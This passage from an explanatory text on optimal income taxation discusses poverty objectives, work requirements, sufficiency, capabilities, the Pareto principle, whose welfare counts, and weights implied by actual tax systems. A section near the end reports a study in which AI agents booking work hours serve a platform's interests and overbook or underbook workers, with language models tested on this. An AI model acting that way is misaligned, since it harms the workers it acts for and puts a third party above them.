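| The two people nearest the line receive $1,000 and $4,000 | 10% | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| The poorest person receives $5,000 | 30% | 8.3% | 2.9% |

A planner that minimizes the headcount, the number of people below the poverty line, gives the poorest person nothing. It would even take $1,000 from that person to lift someone with $11,000 over the line. Amartya Sen made this objection in 1976. In a simulation with only a few workers, the headcount is also hard to learn from, because most small changes to the tax schedule move nobody across the line.

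The poverty gap gives a dollar the same weight for everyone below the poverty line and no weight for anyone above it, so it does not matter which poor person gets the money. The squared gap weights a dollar in proportion to the recipient's shortfall, so a dollar for the poorest person counts ten times as much as a dollar for the person with $11,000.

*A New Distribution Sensitive Index for Measuring Welfare, Poverty, and Inequality* (Kraay, Lakner and colleagues, 2023) proposes an index equal to the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach a reference level. With a reference level of $12,000, the factor is 6 for the poorest person and about 1.1 for the person with $11,000. If the planner applies the index to everybody, minimizing it is the same as maximizing the standard formula with *γ* = 2.

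### Taxes that minimize income poverty

Minimizing the poverty gap, like maximin, leads the planner to raise as much revenue as possible from people above the poverty line without pushing them into poverty. The two objectives differ in how they treat low earners.

In the standard theory, if everyone works, the best marginal tax rate on the lowest earner is zero. *Optimal Non-Linear Income Taxation for the Alleviation of Income Poverty* (Kanbur, Keen and Tuomala, 1990) shows that a planner minimizing income poverty should instead subsidize this person's earnings with a negative rate, provided it is desirable for everyone to work. *Poverty Alleviation and Tax Policy* (Pirttilä and Tuomala, 2003) also finds a case for wage subsidies.

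Suppose a worker can earn $8 an hour and chooses to work 1,000 hours a year. Let the burden of work, in dollars, be the square of the hours worked divided by 250, which is $4,000 for this worker. A cash grant of $4,000 would raise the worker's income to the $12,000 poverty line. So would a subsidy of about $1.80 an hour, a marginal tax rate of −22%, because the worker would respond by working about 1,225 hours. The subsidy costs the government about $2,200, or about $1,800 less than the grant, but it leaves the worker $2,000 worse off than the grant would, counting the burden of the extra hours. A planner that measures only income ignores that loss, just as equality-times-productivity omits the burden of work.

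Even so, Kanbur and colleagues' simulations gave marginal tax rates of 60 to 70% on the poor. The argument for a negative rate applies only to the very poorest. Above them, the planner has the usual reason to withdraw support as earnings rise, because support it leaves in place also goes to people who are not poor.

### Work requirements

Besley and Coate study a government that wants everyone to reach a minimum income at the lowest cost. It can require people to work for their benefits, but the required work produces nothing. If the government knows what each person can earn, and nobody can change their earning ability, the cheapest program is a cash grant with no work requirement. The argument for a work requirement therefore depends on the government not knowing what people can earn, or on people being able to change their earning ability.

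Suppose some people in the target group can earn $16 an hour, and the government can observe neither wages nor earnings. Everyone in the group would claim the $4,000 grant. If the government requires 500 hours of public work, a poor worker, who earns $8 an hour, loses $4,000 in private earnings and needs an $8,000 transfer to reach the poverty line. The $16 worker would give up $8,000 in earnings to collect $8,000 and so has no reason to apply. With the work requirement, the program costs $8,000 per poor person instead of $4,000 per person in the group, so it is cheaper if less than half the group is poor.

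This screening argument weakens once the government can observe earnings. The $16 worker would then have to cut their earnings to $8,000 to pass as poor, and in this example the grant is too small to make that worthwhile. Besley and Coate conclude that the argument is strongest in developing countries, where governments know little about incomes.

Besley and Coate's other argument is about deterrence. If people can reduce their risk of poverty, for instance by finishing school, generous benefits may lead some to make less effort. A work requirement does not help unless it exceeds the 1,000 hours the worker would choose anyway, because below that level the poor replace private work with public work and end up with the same income and hours. The cheapest program has either no requirement or the harshest one poor people would still accept, 1,414 hours in this example.

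| Program for the $8 worker | Total hours of work | Cost to the government | Income | Income minus burden of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Cash grant | 1,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Earnings subsidy | 1,225 | 2,200 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Work requirement for screening | 1,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Work requirement for deterrence | 1,414 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |

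The last program lifts the worker out of income poverty but leaves them no better off than without help. It costs three times as much per poor person as the cash grant, so it saves money only if it cuts the number of poor people by more than two-thirds. Besley and Coate see the same logic in the English Poor Law of 1834, which made the poor enter workhouses to get relief. They add that the deterrent argument fails if poverty means low utility instead of low income, because the government would have to compensate people for every extra hour of required work.

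Screening can still work under that definition, but if people are poor because they dislike work, a work requirement drives away the people the program is for. It also deters people with disabilities that officials cannot easily verify, such as a bad back. Earnings subsidies weaken both arguments for work requirements, since they raise private earnings and make pretending to be poor less attractive.

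### Is it enough that everyone has enough?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a moral argument for focusing on a threshold. In *On Inequality*, he holds that economic inequality is not wrong in itself and that what matters is whether each person has enough, a view philosophers call sufficientarianism (Frankfurt, 2015). In a 1987 essay, he imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only forty units exist. Everyone would die if they shared the units equally, but eight people could survive if each of them got five.

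Maximizing the number of people who have enough makes sense in that example because four units are no better than none. Income is different, since a person with $2,000 benefits from every extra dollar. Critics object that a planner who maximizes the number of people above the threshold would prefer a small gain that lifts one person over it to a large gain for someone far below. The headcount has the same fault, and a sufficientarian can fix it in the same way, by giving more weight to people with larger shortfalls, as the squared poverty gap does.

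The claim that inequality above the threshold does not matter is harder to defend. If the threshold is low, the planner has no reason to care about the difference between a person who barely gets by and a billionaire. If it is high, the planner treats fairly comfortable people as having a claim to help.

Under a sufficiency objective, as long as anyone lacks enough, people above the threshold have zero weight and the planner taxes them for maximum revenue. A view that denies the importance of equality can therefore still recommend very high taxes. Once everyone has enough, every tax schedule that keeps them there gets the same score, including wasteful ones.

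Shields (2017) keeps the threshold but holds that the reasons to benefit people change, rather than disappear, once they have enough, so distribution above the threshold still matters. A designer could express this as a welfare weight that falls steeply up to the threshold and more gently after it. With *γ* = 2 below $12,000 and *γ* = 0.5 above, a dollar has a weight of 4 at $6,000, 1 at the threshold and 0.5 at $48,000. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that sufficientarians should also accept an upper limit on how much anyone may have. Both proposals give the planner a reason to care about people above the first threshold, but they require the designer to choose more numbers.

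### What people are able to do and be

Sen argued in a 1979 lecture that income and utility are both the wrong thing to measure. Money is only a means, and people differ in what they can do with it. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need thousands of dollars more than a neighbor to get around equally well. If the two have the same income, a planner that looks only at income treats them as equally well off. A utilitarian planner might give the disabled person less than the neighbor, if disability reduces the satisfaction from each extra dollar.

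Utility can also mislead because people who have long been deprived may learn to expect little and report that they are content. Sen therefore proposed judging people's lives by their capabilities, meaning the things they have a real opportunity to do or be, such as being healthy, moving about freely or taking part in public life. Opportunity matters as well as outcome, so a person who fasts is in a different position from one who starves, even though they may eat equally little, because the person fasting could choose to eat.

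To turn capability into an objective, a designer needs a list of capabilities. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed ten, including bodily health, education of the mind and control over one's environment. Amartya Sen declined to fix a list and left the choice to public discussion. The designer also needs data on people's opportunities, but most surveys record only what people do.

A designer who targets capabilities has to decide how much weight each one gets. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen's work inspired, converts health, education and income to scores and takes their geometric mean. The three scores get equal weight, but the value this places on a year of life varies widely with a country's income and life expectancy. For a country with an average income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, the formula implies that one more year of life expectancy is worth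 about $58 of annual income per person. With an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80, it is worth about $5,200.

### A policy that nobody prefers

In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) defend a theorem from 2001 that applies to all these objectives. Suppose an objective scores every possible situation, and the score depends on something besides people's utilities. Suppose also that small changes in the amount of some good that everyone values never make the score jump. Then, in some situations, one policy scores higher than another that everyone prefers.

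The proof starts with two situations that everyone finds equally good but that have different scores. Such a pair must exist because the score depends on something besides utility. If everyone in the lower-scoring situation gets a little more of the valued good, everyone prefers that situation, but its score is still lower as long as the addition is small enough.

For example, the $8 worker could receive either the earnings subsidy, which costs $2,200, or a $2,000 cash grant that wastes another $200 on administration. The worker and the taxpayers are equally well off either way, but a planner minimizing poverty prefers the subsidy because it raises the worker's income to $12,000 instead of $10,000. If the $200 were split evenly between the worker and the taxpayers instead of wasted, everyone would prefer the grant. But the worker's income with the grant would be only $10,100, so the planner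 would still choose the subsidy.

This conclusion assumes that taxpayers care only about their own money. They may also dislike living among poor people, or want the worker to have a decent income. Wane's *The Optimal Income Tax When Poverty Is a Public "Bad"* treats poverty as something that lowers other people's utility, like pollution, and finds that marginal tax rates should be negative for at least the less skilled. If the taxpayers would together pay more than $100 to keep the worker out of poverty, they no longer prefer the grant, and a welfarist planner may choose the subsidy too.

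Another reply gives up the condition that the score never jumps. Chang (2000) points out in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* that a planner could use fairness only to break ties between policies that are equally good by utility. He also describes a stronger role for fairness as a right that people can waive, where the planner chooses the fairest policy unless everyone prefers another. A poverty planner following this rule would first select the subsidy, then replace it with the grant, which everyone prefers.

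In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000), Kaplow and Shavell object that such a rule lets the tiniest saving in administrative costs outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this happens only when everyone agrees to the exchange. Kaplow and Shavell also object that the ranking of two policies can depend on whether a third is possible. Chang accepts this as a consequence of letting people waive their rights. This dependence would be a practical problem for an AI planner, which might have to reverse earlier rankings as it discovers new tax schedules. But in a country with millions of taxpayers, few alternatives would have everyone's support, and Chang expects the rule to change very few decisions.

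In 2003, Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang argued that although the theorem requires an objective to depend only on utilities within a given society, fairness may still influence which function of utilities that society uses. Kaplow and Shavell agree, but consider this irrelevant to the fairness principles they criticize, which give weight to things other than utility within a single society. The point still matters for tax design. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's reference wage reflects a fairness judgment, yet their objective respects the Pareto principle. Saez and Stantcheva's weights for poverty relief also respect it for small reforms.

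A planner could also refuse to treat unanimous preferences as decisive when people have had few options. The $8 worker may stop at 1,000 hours because there is no childcare after that. The worker is still better off with the grant than with the subsidy under that limit, so the planner has a reason to provide childcare but not to overrule the worker. The case for overruling is stronger if a lack of options has changed what the worker wants, as in Sen's example of people who learn to expect little. The worker may then sincerely prefer the grant, and taxpayers may agree because it is cheaper, but their agreement is weak evidence that the grant is better for the worker. To justify the subsidy, the planner would need to know what the worker would want after having had better options, and the planner cannot learn that from earnings records.

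## Whose welfare counts in the objective?

A planner needs a list of people, whether it adds up utilities, counts the poor or looks for the worst-off person. In practice the designer supplies that list, often just by choosing a dataset. Anyone missing from the list has a weight of zero. People on it may still have a low weight, or they may have the same weight as everyone else while the planner's estimate of their welfare is wrong. All three errors can lead to the same tax schedule, but better data can correct only the wrong estimate.

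### Drawing up the list

A national income tax reaches nearly all residents, but a designer could decide to count only citizens' welfare. Resident foreigners would then matter to the planner only as a source of revenue. If the law allowed separate treatment, the planner would tax them at the revenue-maximizing rate and pay them no grant.

If everyone faces the same tax schedule, the effect of leaving people out of the objective depends on what they earn. Excluding a tenth of the people at every income changes nothing, because it lowers all the average weights in the same proportion. If the excluded people are mostly low earners, the average weight at the bottom falls relative to the rest, and the grant shrinks for citizens and foreigners alike.

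The effect of counting citizens abroad depends on whether the government can tax them. Most countries tax people where they live, so counting emigrants changes the tax schedule little. The United States also taxes its citizens abroad, and a planner that counted only residents would set taxes on those abroad to raise as much revenue as possible.

Migration causes a further problem because it changes the list of people whose welfare counts. Suppose nine residents have $50,000 each. A migrant who had $5,000 at home arrives, earns $20,000 and pays $1,000 in tax, which the nine share. All ten people are better off, but average income falls from $50,000 to $47,000, and the AI Economist's equality-times-productivity score falls from 450,000 to about 439,000. A planner maximizing either measure would keep the migrant out, and would also gain from driving poor residents abroad. Fixing the list before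 comparing policies avoids this, but the designer then has to decide whether to include the migrant.

The objective can accidentally leave out people who file no tax return. Many of them have little or no income, so a planner trained on tax records may have no data on the people a maximin objective is meant to help. In the earlier example with freeloaders, the best tax rate was 53% when all non-workers counted equally. If half of them are missing from the data, the calculated rate falls to 42%. Household surveys cover many non-filers but usually omit people in prisons, nursing homes and homeless encampments.

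### Households as single units

Many tax systems treat a married couple as one taxpayer. An objective that adds up the logarithm of income over tax returns values an extra dollar for a couple with $60,000 half as much as an extra dollar for a single person with $30,000, although each of the three people may have the same amount to spend. The two dollars count equally if the objective adds up over people and assigns each spouse half of the couple's income. Because people who live together can share a home and a car, economists often divide household income by the square root of the number of members rather than by the number itself.

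Every such adjustment assumes that household members share their income. If one spouse controls $45,000 of the $60,000 and the other $15,000, then under logarithmic utility a dollar is worth twice as much to the poorer spouse as an equal split implies. Slemrod (2025), in *Taxing Identity*, points out that women spend a larger share of the money they control on food, education and health care, which benefits their children. Which parent receives a benefit may therefore matter as much as its size, but a simulator that models each household as a single decision-maker, as TaxAgent's does, cannot show the effect of who receives it.

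### What happens if foreigners count equally?

Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002), in *Why World Redistribution Fails*, calculated optimal taxes, each with a single rate and an equal grant, for 118 countries with about 93% of the world's population. They compared a world in which each country redistributes only among its own residents with one in which a single planner taxes everybody and counts everybody's welfare equally.

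Redistribution through national taxes hardly affects world inequality, because most inequality is between countries. The Gini index of consumption is 0.695 with no taxes and 0.689 when every country has its optimal tax. A world income tax of 62%, with a grant of $3,112 for everyone, lowers the index to 0.25. The grant is larger than the actual income per person in 73 countries. Even the richest Indians gain, while average welfare falls in the 25 richest countries. Americans give up $16,432 on average, about half of what they earn.

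The table shows how the results depend on inequality aversion. Kopczuk and colleagues apply their parameter to utilities, and the first column gives the approximate equivalent *γ* for people with the same amount of leisure.

| Aversion to unequal consumption (*γ*) | US rate, counting only Americans | Grant in the US | World rate | World grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30% | $9,244 | 60% | $3,061 |
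| 1.4 | 36% | $10,373 | 62% | $3,112 |
| 2.5 | 41% | $11,252 | 64% | $3,162 |

Tripling *γ* raises the US rate by 11 percentage points. Including the rest of the world's welfare in the objective raises the rate by 23 to 30 points and cuts an American's grant by about two-thirds.

The size of these transfers depends on a simple model. In it, average hours of work fall by more than half under the world tax, mostly in poor countries. The model ignores any effect on investment or growth and assumes that nothing is lost to corruption or administration. Kopczuk and colleagues do account for local services, such as haircuts, that cannot be traded across borders. As money flows into India, the price of these services rises twentyfold, which makes each dollar of aid less useful.

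### The weight implied by foreign aid

US foreign aid in 1998 came to $33 per American. Kopczuk and colleagues asked what Pareto weight on foreigners would make so little aid optimal. A government that is content with its aid budget must value the last dollar equally abroad and at home. In the model, if everyone counted equally, a dollar that reached Ethiopia would raise social welfare about 2,000 times as much as a dollar in the United States. The implied weight is therefore 1/2,000, or 0.0005, for an Ethiopian, compared with 0.0035 for an Indian and an average of 0.16 for all foreigners.

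These figures reflect both how much a government cares about foreigners and how much aid it expects to be wasted. The 0.0005 could describe a government that cares about Ethiopians and Americans equally but believes that only one aid dollar in 2,000 arrives. If the government expected 5% to arrive, the same figure would imply a weight of 0.01 on Ethiopians' welfare. The figures also depend on the assumed inequality aversion. The weight on an Indian is 0.0235 at the lowest *γ* in the table and 0.0001 at the highest. Aid is also voluntary, so a country that cares about foreigners may leave the giving to others.

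The amount of aid has little influence on the inferred weights, because doubling $33 would barely change anyone's marginal utility. These weights are roughly those of a planner who values a dollar equally in Ethiopia and the United States, which is the international version of the "plutocratic" weights described at the start. A weight of 0.0005 can therefore come from adding up dollars across borders and need not reflect contempt for foreigners.

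### What voters in rich countries accept

Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, surveyed 12,001 people in the United States, Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and seven European countries. Among respondents who were not indifferent, 64% supported a tax on the world's richest 3% that would move 5% of world income to poverty reduction in poorer countries. When respondents used sliders to design their own global redistribution, nearly half chose one that would make them poorer, and fewer than 10% chose one that would make them richer.

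In the survey, 45% of respondents said they vote for the interests of all humans or all sentient beings, and 32% said they vote for those of their fellow citizens. But they somewhat favored their own country when they divided the revenue of a global wealth tax among five uses. On average, they gave 26% to domestic education and health care and 17.5% to services in low-income countries. These shares are not welfare weights, because people tend to give something to every option. A planner that counted everyone equally would probably send nearly all of the money abroad.

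Survey respondents may overstate their support for global redistribution, so Fabre tested for this. Before respondents knew the topic, they chose between random political programs. Including a tax on millionaires that sent 30% of its revenue to low-income countries made a program 4 percentage points more likely to win, and cutting development aid made it 4 points less likely. The effects are modest but similar to those of many domestic policies. Few people mentioned global inequality when asked an open-ended question about their concerns, which may be why politicians rarely campaign on it.

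The public seems to want much more redistribution than the aid budget provides, but much less than counting everyone's welfare equally would require. In Kopczuk and colleagues' model, the United States alone transfers about a sixth of world income, over three times the total in Fabre's tax proposal.

### The discount rate as a weight on future people

Today's taxes affect people not yet born, through public debt, investment and the climate. A planner that discounts their utility at a rate *ρ* per year gives someone who lives *t* years from now a Pareto weight of 1/(1 + *ρ*)^*t*. At 1.5%, the rate in William Nordhaus's 2007 climate model, a person living a century from now counts 23% as much as a person today. At 0.1%, the rate Nicholas Stern's 2006 climate policy review used to allow for the risk of human extinction, that person counts 90% as much.

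The discount rate for money is higher if people are getting richer, because an extra dollar does less for richer people. If consumption grows by 2% a year, it is about seven times as high after a century. With *γ* = 1, a dollar in a century is worth 14% as much as a dollar today, even to a planner that counts every generation's utility equally. This part of the discount treats future people the same way as rich people alive now. Discounting utility as well, by 1.5% a year, lowers the value to 3%, and this second discount depends only on when someone lives. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting utility "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Its defenders reply that without it, a planner might demand enormous sacrifices from the present generation to benefit later ones.

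Reinforcement-learning systems usually have a discount factor too, which programmers often choose to make training work better. If one step is a year, a factor of 0.99 gives someone living a century from now 37% of the weight of someone living today. A simulation that ends after ten tax years, like the AI Economist's, gives no weight to anyone living after that.

Taxes and child benefits may affect how many people are born. A planner that maximizes total utility counts an additional life as a gain whenever that person's utility is above zero, while one that maximizes average utility counts it as a gain only if the person is better off than average.

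### Should identity affect the weight?

The standard social welfare function is anonymous: its score stays the same if two people swap situations. A designer who weights people differently by race, religion or gender violates this condition. Governments have often done so. Slemrod recounts that Rome imposed a special tax on Jews after the destruction of the temple in Jerusalem, and that Catholics in England paid double land tax until 1794. Other governments taxed kosher meat or the slaughter of pigs, which fell on the intended group without naming it. A planner with unequal weights for each religion could find similar taxes, even if the law barred it from using religion directly.

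An anonymous planner, who counts everyone's utility equally, may still have reasons to tax groups differently. If women change their working hours more than men in response to taxes, as many studies have found, cutting women's tax rates loses less revenue than cutting men's. Identity can also serve as a tag. The legal scholar Dorothy Brown argues that, because of discrimination, Black Americans have less ability to pay than white Americans with the same income. If $50,000 gives a Black household the living standard that $45,000 gives a white one, then with *γ* = 1 its dollars should get 11% more weight than its income suggests. The extra weight corrects the measurement of living standards and does not favor anyone. Slemrod considers this the most promising justification for taxes based on identity, but says economists still have to establish the size of the gap.

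Removing identity from the data does not guarantee equal treatment. The US tax authority selects returns for audit without knowing the taxpayer's race, yet research that Slemrod cites found that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Among people who claim the tax credit for low earners, much of the gap arose because officials chose to prioritize overclaimed credits over other kinds of noncompliance.

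Differences in tax rates between groups can also have acceptable causes. Unmarried American women pay an average federal income tax rate of 6.3%, compared with 10.9% for unmarried men, mostly because the women earn less and more often live with dependents. To check a planner's taxes for bias, a designer therefore has to compare people with similar incomes and family circumstances and decide which differences in circumstances justify different taxes.

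A harder case is a person whose utility rises when a rival group does badly. A utilitarian planner would count that pleasure, so the pleasure of a large hostile majority could outweigh a small minority's losses. Some theorists would exclude such preferences from the objective. Slemrod reports Kaplow and Shavell's objection that a planner who excludes them may choose policies that make everyone worse off.

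### When an AI agent chooses a person's income

All income-based weights assume that income indicates how well off someone is. Zhang, Xu and Chen argue in *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) that this link weakens when an AI agent decides how much a person works, for example by accepting shifts on their behalf. The agent may misunderstand what the worker wants or serve a platform that wants more work done. The government sees the resulting income but not the rule the agent used to decide how much the person works.

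Take the worker from the poverty example, who earns $8 an hour and would choose 1,000 hours. Suppose an agent books 1,250 hours. The worker now earns $10,000, but the burden of the work is worth $6,250, which leaves $3,750. A planner that sees $10,000 and assumes a free choice would infer a more skilled person with a burden of $5,000 and $5,000 left over. If utility is the logarithm of what is left, the worker's true welfare weight is a third higher than the planner thinks. (The error disappears for a utilitarian planner if the burden of work enters utility separately, because the weight then depends only on consumption, which the planner can work out from income and taxes.)

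Correct weights are not enough, however. The usual tax formula assumes that people would be almost as well off without the last dollars they earn. The overbooked worker would be better off without them, since working one hour less means losing $8 in pay but avoiding effort worth about $10. Zhang and colleagues prove that two economies can have the same incomes, responses to taxes and welfare weights, yet gain different amounts from the same reform.

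In the earlier example of 1,000 taxpayers, the best rate at $50,000 was 39% before counting this effect. If agents book people for too much work, so that each dollar of lost earnings brings a net benefit worth 10 cents of public money, the best rate rises to 45%. It falls to 33% if agents book too little work and each lost dollar does 10 cents of harm.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how five language models choose weekly hours for workers at different wages. The models saw a welfare score for every option and, when told to maximize it, did so almost every time. When the instructions added a platform's interest in completed work, Claude still picked the best option in 711 of 720 runs. GPT-mini chose too many hours in 196 runs and too few in 11. GLM more often chose too few, mainly for high earners, and Qwen often erred in both directions. GPT-mini and Qwen chose too many hours mostly for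 the two lowest-paid workers, for whom an error in the welfare weight matters most. These were recommendations in a laboratory, and it is unknown how far real workers' incomes depend on such agents.

Letting workers override the agent would address overbooking more directly than taxes would. For the tax calculation, Zhang and colleagues suggest combining audit records of what agents recommended with surveys of the hours people want to work. Even rough evidence would help. If it showed only that the effect of a lost dollar is between a 10-cent benefit and a 10-cent harm, the best tax rate in the example would be between 33% and 45%.

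## What weights do existing tax systems imply?

The formula for the best tax rate converts welfare weights into taxes. Economists can also run it backward, starting from a country's existing taxes and solving for the weights that would make them optimal, called inverse-optimum weights. These weights depend on an assumption about how strongly people respond to taxes, and on the assumption that someone designed the whole tax system with a single aim. A designer who uses them to avoid choosing an objective therefore hasn't fully replaced a moral choice with a measurement.

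### Running the formula backward

In the formula, *G* is the average welfare weight of people above a given income. Solving for it gives

*G* = 1 − *a* × *e* × *T*′ ÷ (1 − *T*′)

Suppose the marginal tax rate on top incomes is 45%, *a* is 1.5 and the elasticity of taxable income *e* is 0.25. Then *T*′ ÷ (1 − *T*′) is 0.82, and multiplying by 1.5 and 0.25 gives 0.31. The implied weight on top earners is 1 − 0.31, or about 0.69. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same tax rate implies a weight of about 0.39.

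| Actual top rate | Implied weight if *e* = 0.25 | If *e* = 0.5 | If *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 45% | 0.69 | 0.39 | −0.23 |
| 60% | 0.44 | −0.13 | −1.25 |

Economists find the weights of people with lower incomes by comparing *G* at different incomes. In the earlier example of 1,000 taxpayers, the rate at 50,000 dollars was 30%, *a* was 2.5 and *e* was 0.25. These numbers imply an average weight of 0.73 for the 400 people above that income. Weights average one over the whole population, so the other 600 people have an average weight of 1.18. Suppose 100 of those 400 people earn more than 100,000 dollars, where the rate is 40% and *a* is 2. Their average weight is 0.67, which leaves an average of 0.75 for the 300 people in between. Narrower income bands give a weight for every income, but they magnify small errors in the data.

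A negative weight means that an extra dollar for that person counts as a loss, even if it costs nobody else anything. In the table, a 45% rate implies a negative weight on top earners when the elasticity is 1, because revenue then peaks at a rate of 40%. A small rate cut worth one dollar to top earners would raise revenue by 23 cents, which the government could share among everyone else, so everyone would gain. No planner that follows the Pareto principle would leave the rate at 45%, however little it cared about the rich. A negative weight is therefore evidence either that the tax is wasteful or that the economist has the wrong elasticity or income distribution.

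### Negative weights in France?

Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, applied the method to 1995 French household data, using a computer model of the tax and benefit rules. They tried elasticities of 0.1 and 0.5. French estimates were between 0.1 and 0.2 for men and averaged about 0.5 for married women.

When Bourguignon and Spadaro counted only income taxes and benefits, the weights for single workers were positive and fell with income at both elasticities. They then added health insurance contributions, which are roughly proportional to wages although everyone gets much the same coverage. This raised marginal rates by about 15 percentage points. At an elasticity of 0.5, the top 5% of earners then had negative weights, while at 0.1 all weights stayed positive. The weights at the top turned negative at an elasticity of about 0.35.

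The result also depends on how quickly very high earning ability thins out. With the French statistical office's estimates and an elasticity of 0.5, revenue peaks at a rate of about 50%. The highest marginal rate in the sample was 57%, which is above that peak, so the weight at the top is negative. But the economist Thomas Piketty had estimated that the very highest incomes thin out more slowly, which puts the peak at 58.8% and makes the weight slightly positive.

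Bourguignon and Spadaro offer three explanations for the negative weights. French officials may have believed that people respond little to taxes, they may have been willing to make the rich worse off for no one's benefit, or they may not have been maximizing anything. No one can tell from the tax schedule alone which explanation is right.

### Why are American weights so flat?

The puzzle in the United States is that the rich have so much weight. In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016) used official income data and federal income tax rates to calculate weights for each year from 1979 to 2010. At an elasticity of 0.3, the top 1% had a weight above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010. Diamond and Saez calculate that, with logarithmic utility, a dollar for the average member of this group should count only 3.9% as much as a dollar for the median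 family. The weights were also nearly equal for everyone up to the 80th percentile, although logarithmic utility would make a dollar at an income of $60,000 count a third as much as a dollar at $20,000.

A higher elasticity would lower the top weight, but only an elasticity of about 1 to 1.4 would bring it near zero. The US Congressional Budget Office puts the elasticity of labor supply at 0.1 to 0.3. Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that at least one of three common beliefs must be false: that tax policy reflects the public's values, that the public thinks people respond to taxes about as much as economists estimate, or that the public gives very little weight to the richest.

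Lockwood and Weinzierl found no good evidence that Americans believe people respond very strongly to taxes. Surveys consistently show that most Americans want high earners to pay more, which suggests that policy does not reflect public values. But in a new survey by Lockwood and Weinzierl, the answers seemed to depend on what information respondents received, so the two economists leave the question open.

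The weights also depend on the year. The implied weight on the top 1% was much lower in 1980, when the top rate on earnings was 50%, than in 1990, after the Tax Reform Act of 1986 had cut the rate to 28%. Americans may have become more favorable to the rich during the 1980s. But the act also restricted deductions, so the 50% rate may have overstated what high earners paid on an extra dollar. A designer who wants to copy "American values" would have to decide which year's taxes to infer them from.

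### Weights as the cost of a transfer

In *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, Hendren (2020) interprets a person's weight as what it costs the government to make that person one dollar better off through the tax schedule. This interpretation does not require anyone to approve of the tax system. If nobody changed their behavior, the cost would be one dollar for everyone. In practice, a tax cut for high earners encourages them to earn more, and the extra revenue covers part of the cost. Larger tax credits for low earners cost more than their face value because some people adjust their earnings to get a bigger credit.

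Using all US income tax returns for 2012, Hendren estimates that the government's cost of giving people a dollar through the tax schedule falls from about $1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution to $0.65 at the top. By making taxes less progressive, the government could therefore give the rich about $1.77 for each dollar it takes from the poor. The exact numbers depend on how strongly people respond to taxes, but whatever the size of the response, the cost is generally above a dollar for people with incomes below about $43,000 and below a dollar for people above that.

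Suppose a new trade rule would give the rich $150 and cost the poor $100. Adding up dollars favors the rule. But the government could produce the same gains and losses through taxes. Taking $100 from the poor would save it $115, and giving the rich $150 would cost it $97.50, leaving $17.50 to share out. Everyone would prefer this tax change to the trade rule, so the rule is inefficient. This does not show that either change is desirable, since both hurt the poor. The argument improves on the earlier defense of adding up dollars by including the cost of compensating the losers.

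### Comparing countries

*Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* (2014) applied the inverse method to 17 European Union countries and the United States, estimating people's responses to taxes from the same data. Lockwood and Weinzierl note that, in this line of work, American weights are quite flat compared with those in many European countries.

A macroeconomic comparison of France and the United States seems at first to contradict Hendren's results. *The Welfare of Nations* (Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues, 2024) models both countries from 1995 to 2007, including public debt and taxes on labor, capital and consumption. It finds that American weights mostly rise with income and are highest for the rich. French weights are highest for people with low incomes, fall as income rises, then rise again near the top.

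These are Pareto weights, which multiply a person's utility, while Hendren's weights apply to dollars. With logarithmic utility and equal Pareto weights, an extra dollar would count four times as much for the person who consumes 20,000 dollars as for the person who consumes 80,000. If it counts only 1.77 times as much, the richer person's utility must have about 2.3 times the weight of the poorer person's. The same tax system can therefore favor the poor when economists measure weights in dollars and the rich when they measure them in utility.

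Le Grand and colleagues also calculate what would happen if the United States set its taxes using French weights. The Gini index of wealth would fall from 0.78 to 0.63, compared with 0.68 in France. But many different sets of weights fit each country's taxes, because the model contains many kinds of people and only a few taxes. From the sets that fit, they choose the one closest to equal Pareto weights, so their estimates depend on this assumption as well as on the data.

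### What Dutch parties propose

Actual taxes are usually compromises between parties, while an election platform shows what one party wants. The Netherlands has unusually good data on platforms, because its main parties submit detailed tax and benefit plans to the CPB, an official economic research bureau, before each national election.

Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016), in *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class*, inferred welfare weights from the plans of four parties for the 2002 Dutch election. The Socialist Party proposed a 72% rate on incomes above about 213,000 euros, while the conservative-liberal VVD wanted to cut the top rate by three percentage points. The left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the right-wing parties did. But the differences were small, and every party's weights were close to those implied by the existing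 system.

All four parties gave middle incomes more weight than the poor. A planner that gives priority to the poor would start with high marginal tax rates and lower them as income rises toward the most common level, about 30,000 euros, as in Saez's simulations. Dutch rates instead start low and rise toward 30,000 euros, where the government withdraws rent and child subsidies. The formula fits this pattern only if the middle gets more weight than the bottom.

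In the 2016 paper, every party gave the rich a slightly negative weight. In the published version, *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) describe these weights as close to zero. So even the VVD proposed to tax the rich at close to the rate that raises the most revenue.

These weights are not a reliable guide to the parties' moral views. Zoutman and colleagues suggest that parties may favor the middle because elections are won there, and may stay close to the existing system because they will need coalition partners. They also point out that the CPB's published budget figures left out people's responses to taxes. The figures therefore overstated how much revenue a higher top rate would raise. The inverse method assumes that the party knew the true response, so the resulting weights make a party that raised the top rate look hostile to the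 rich.

### Who received PROGRESA transfers?

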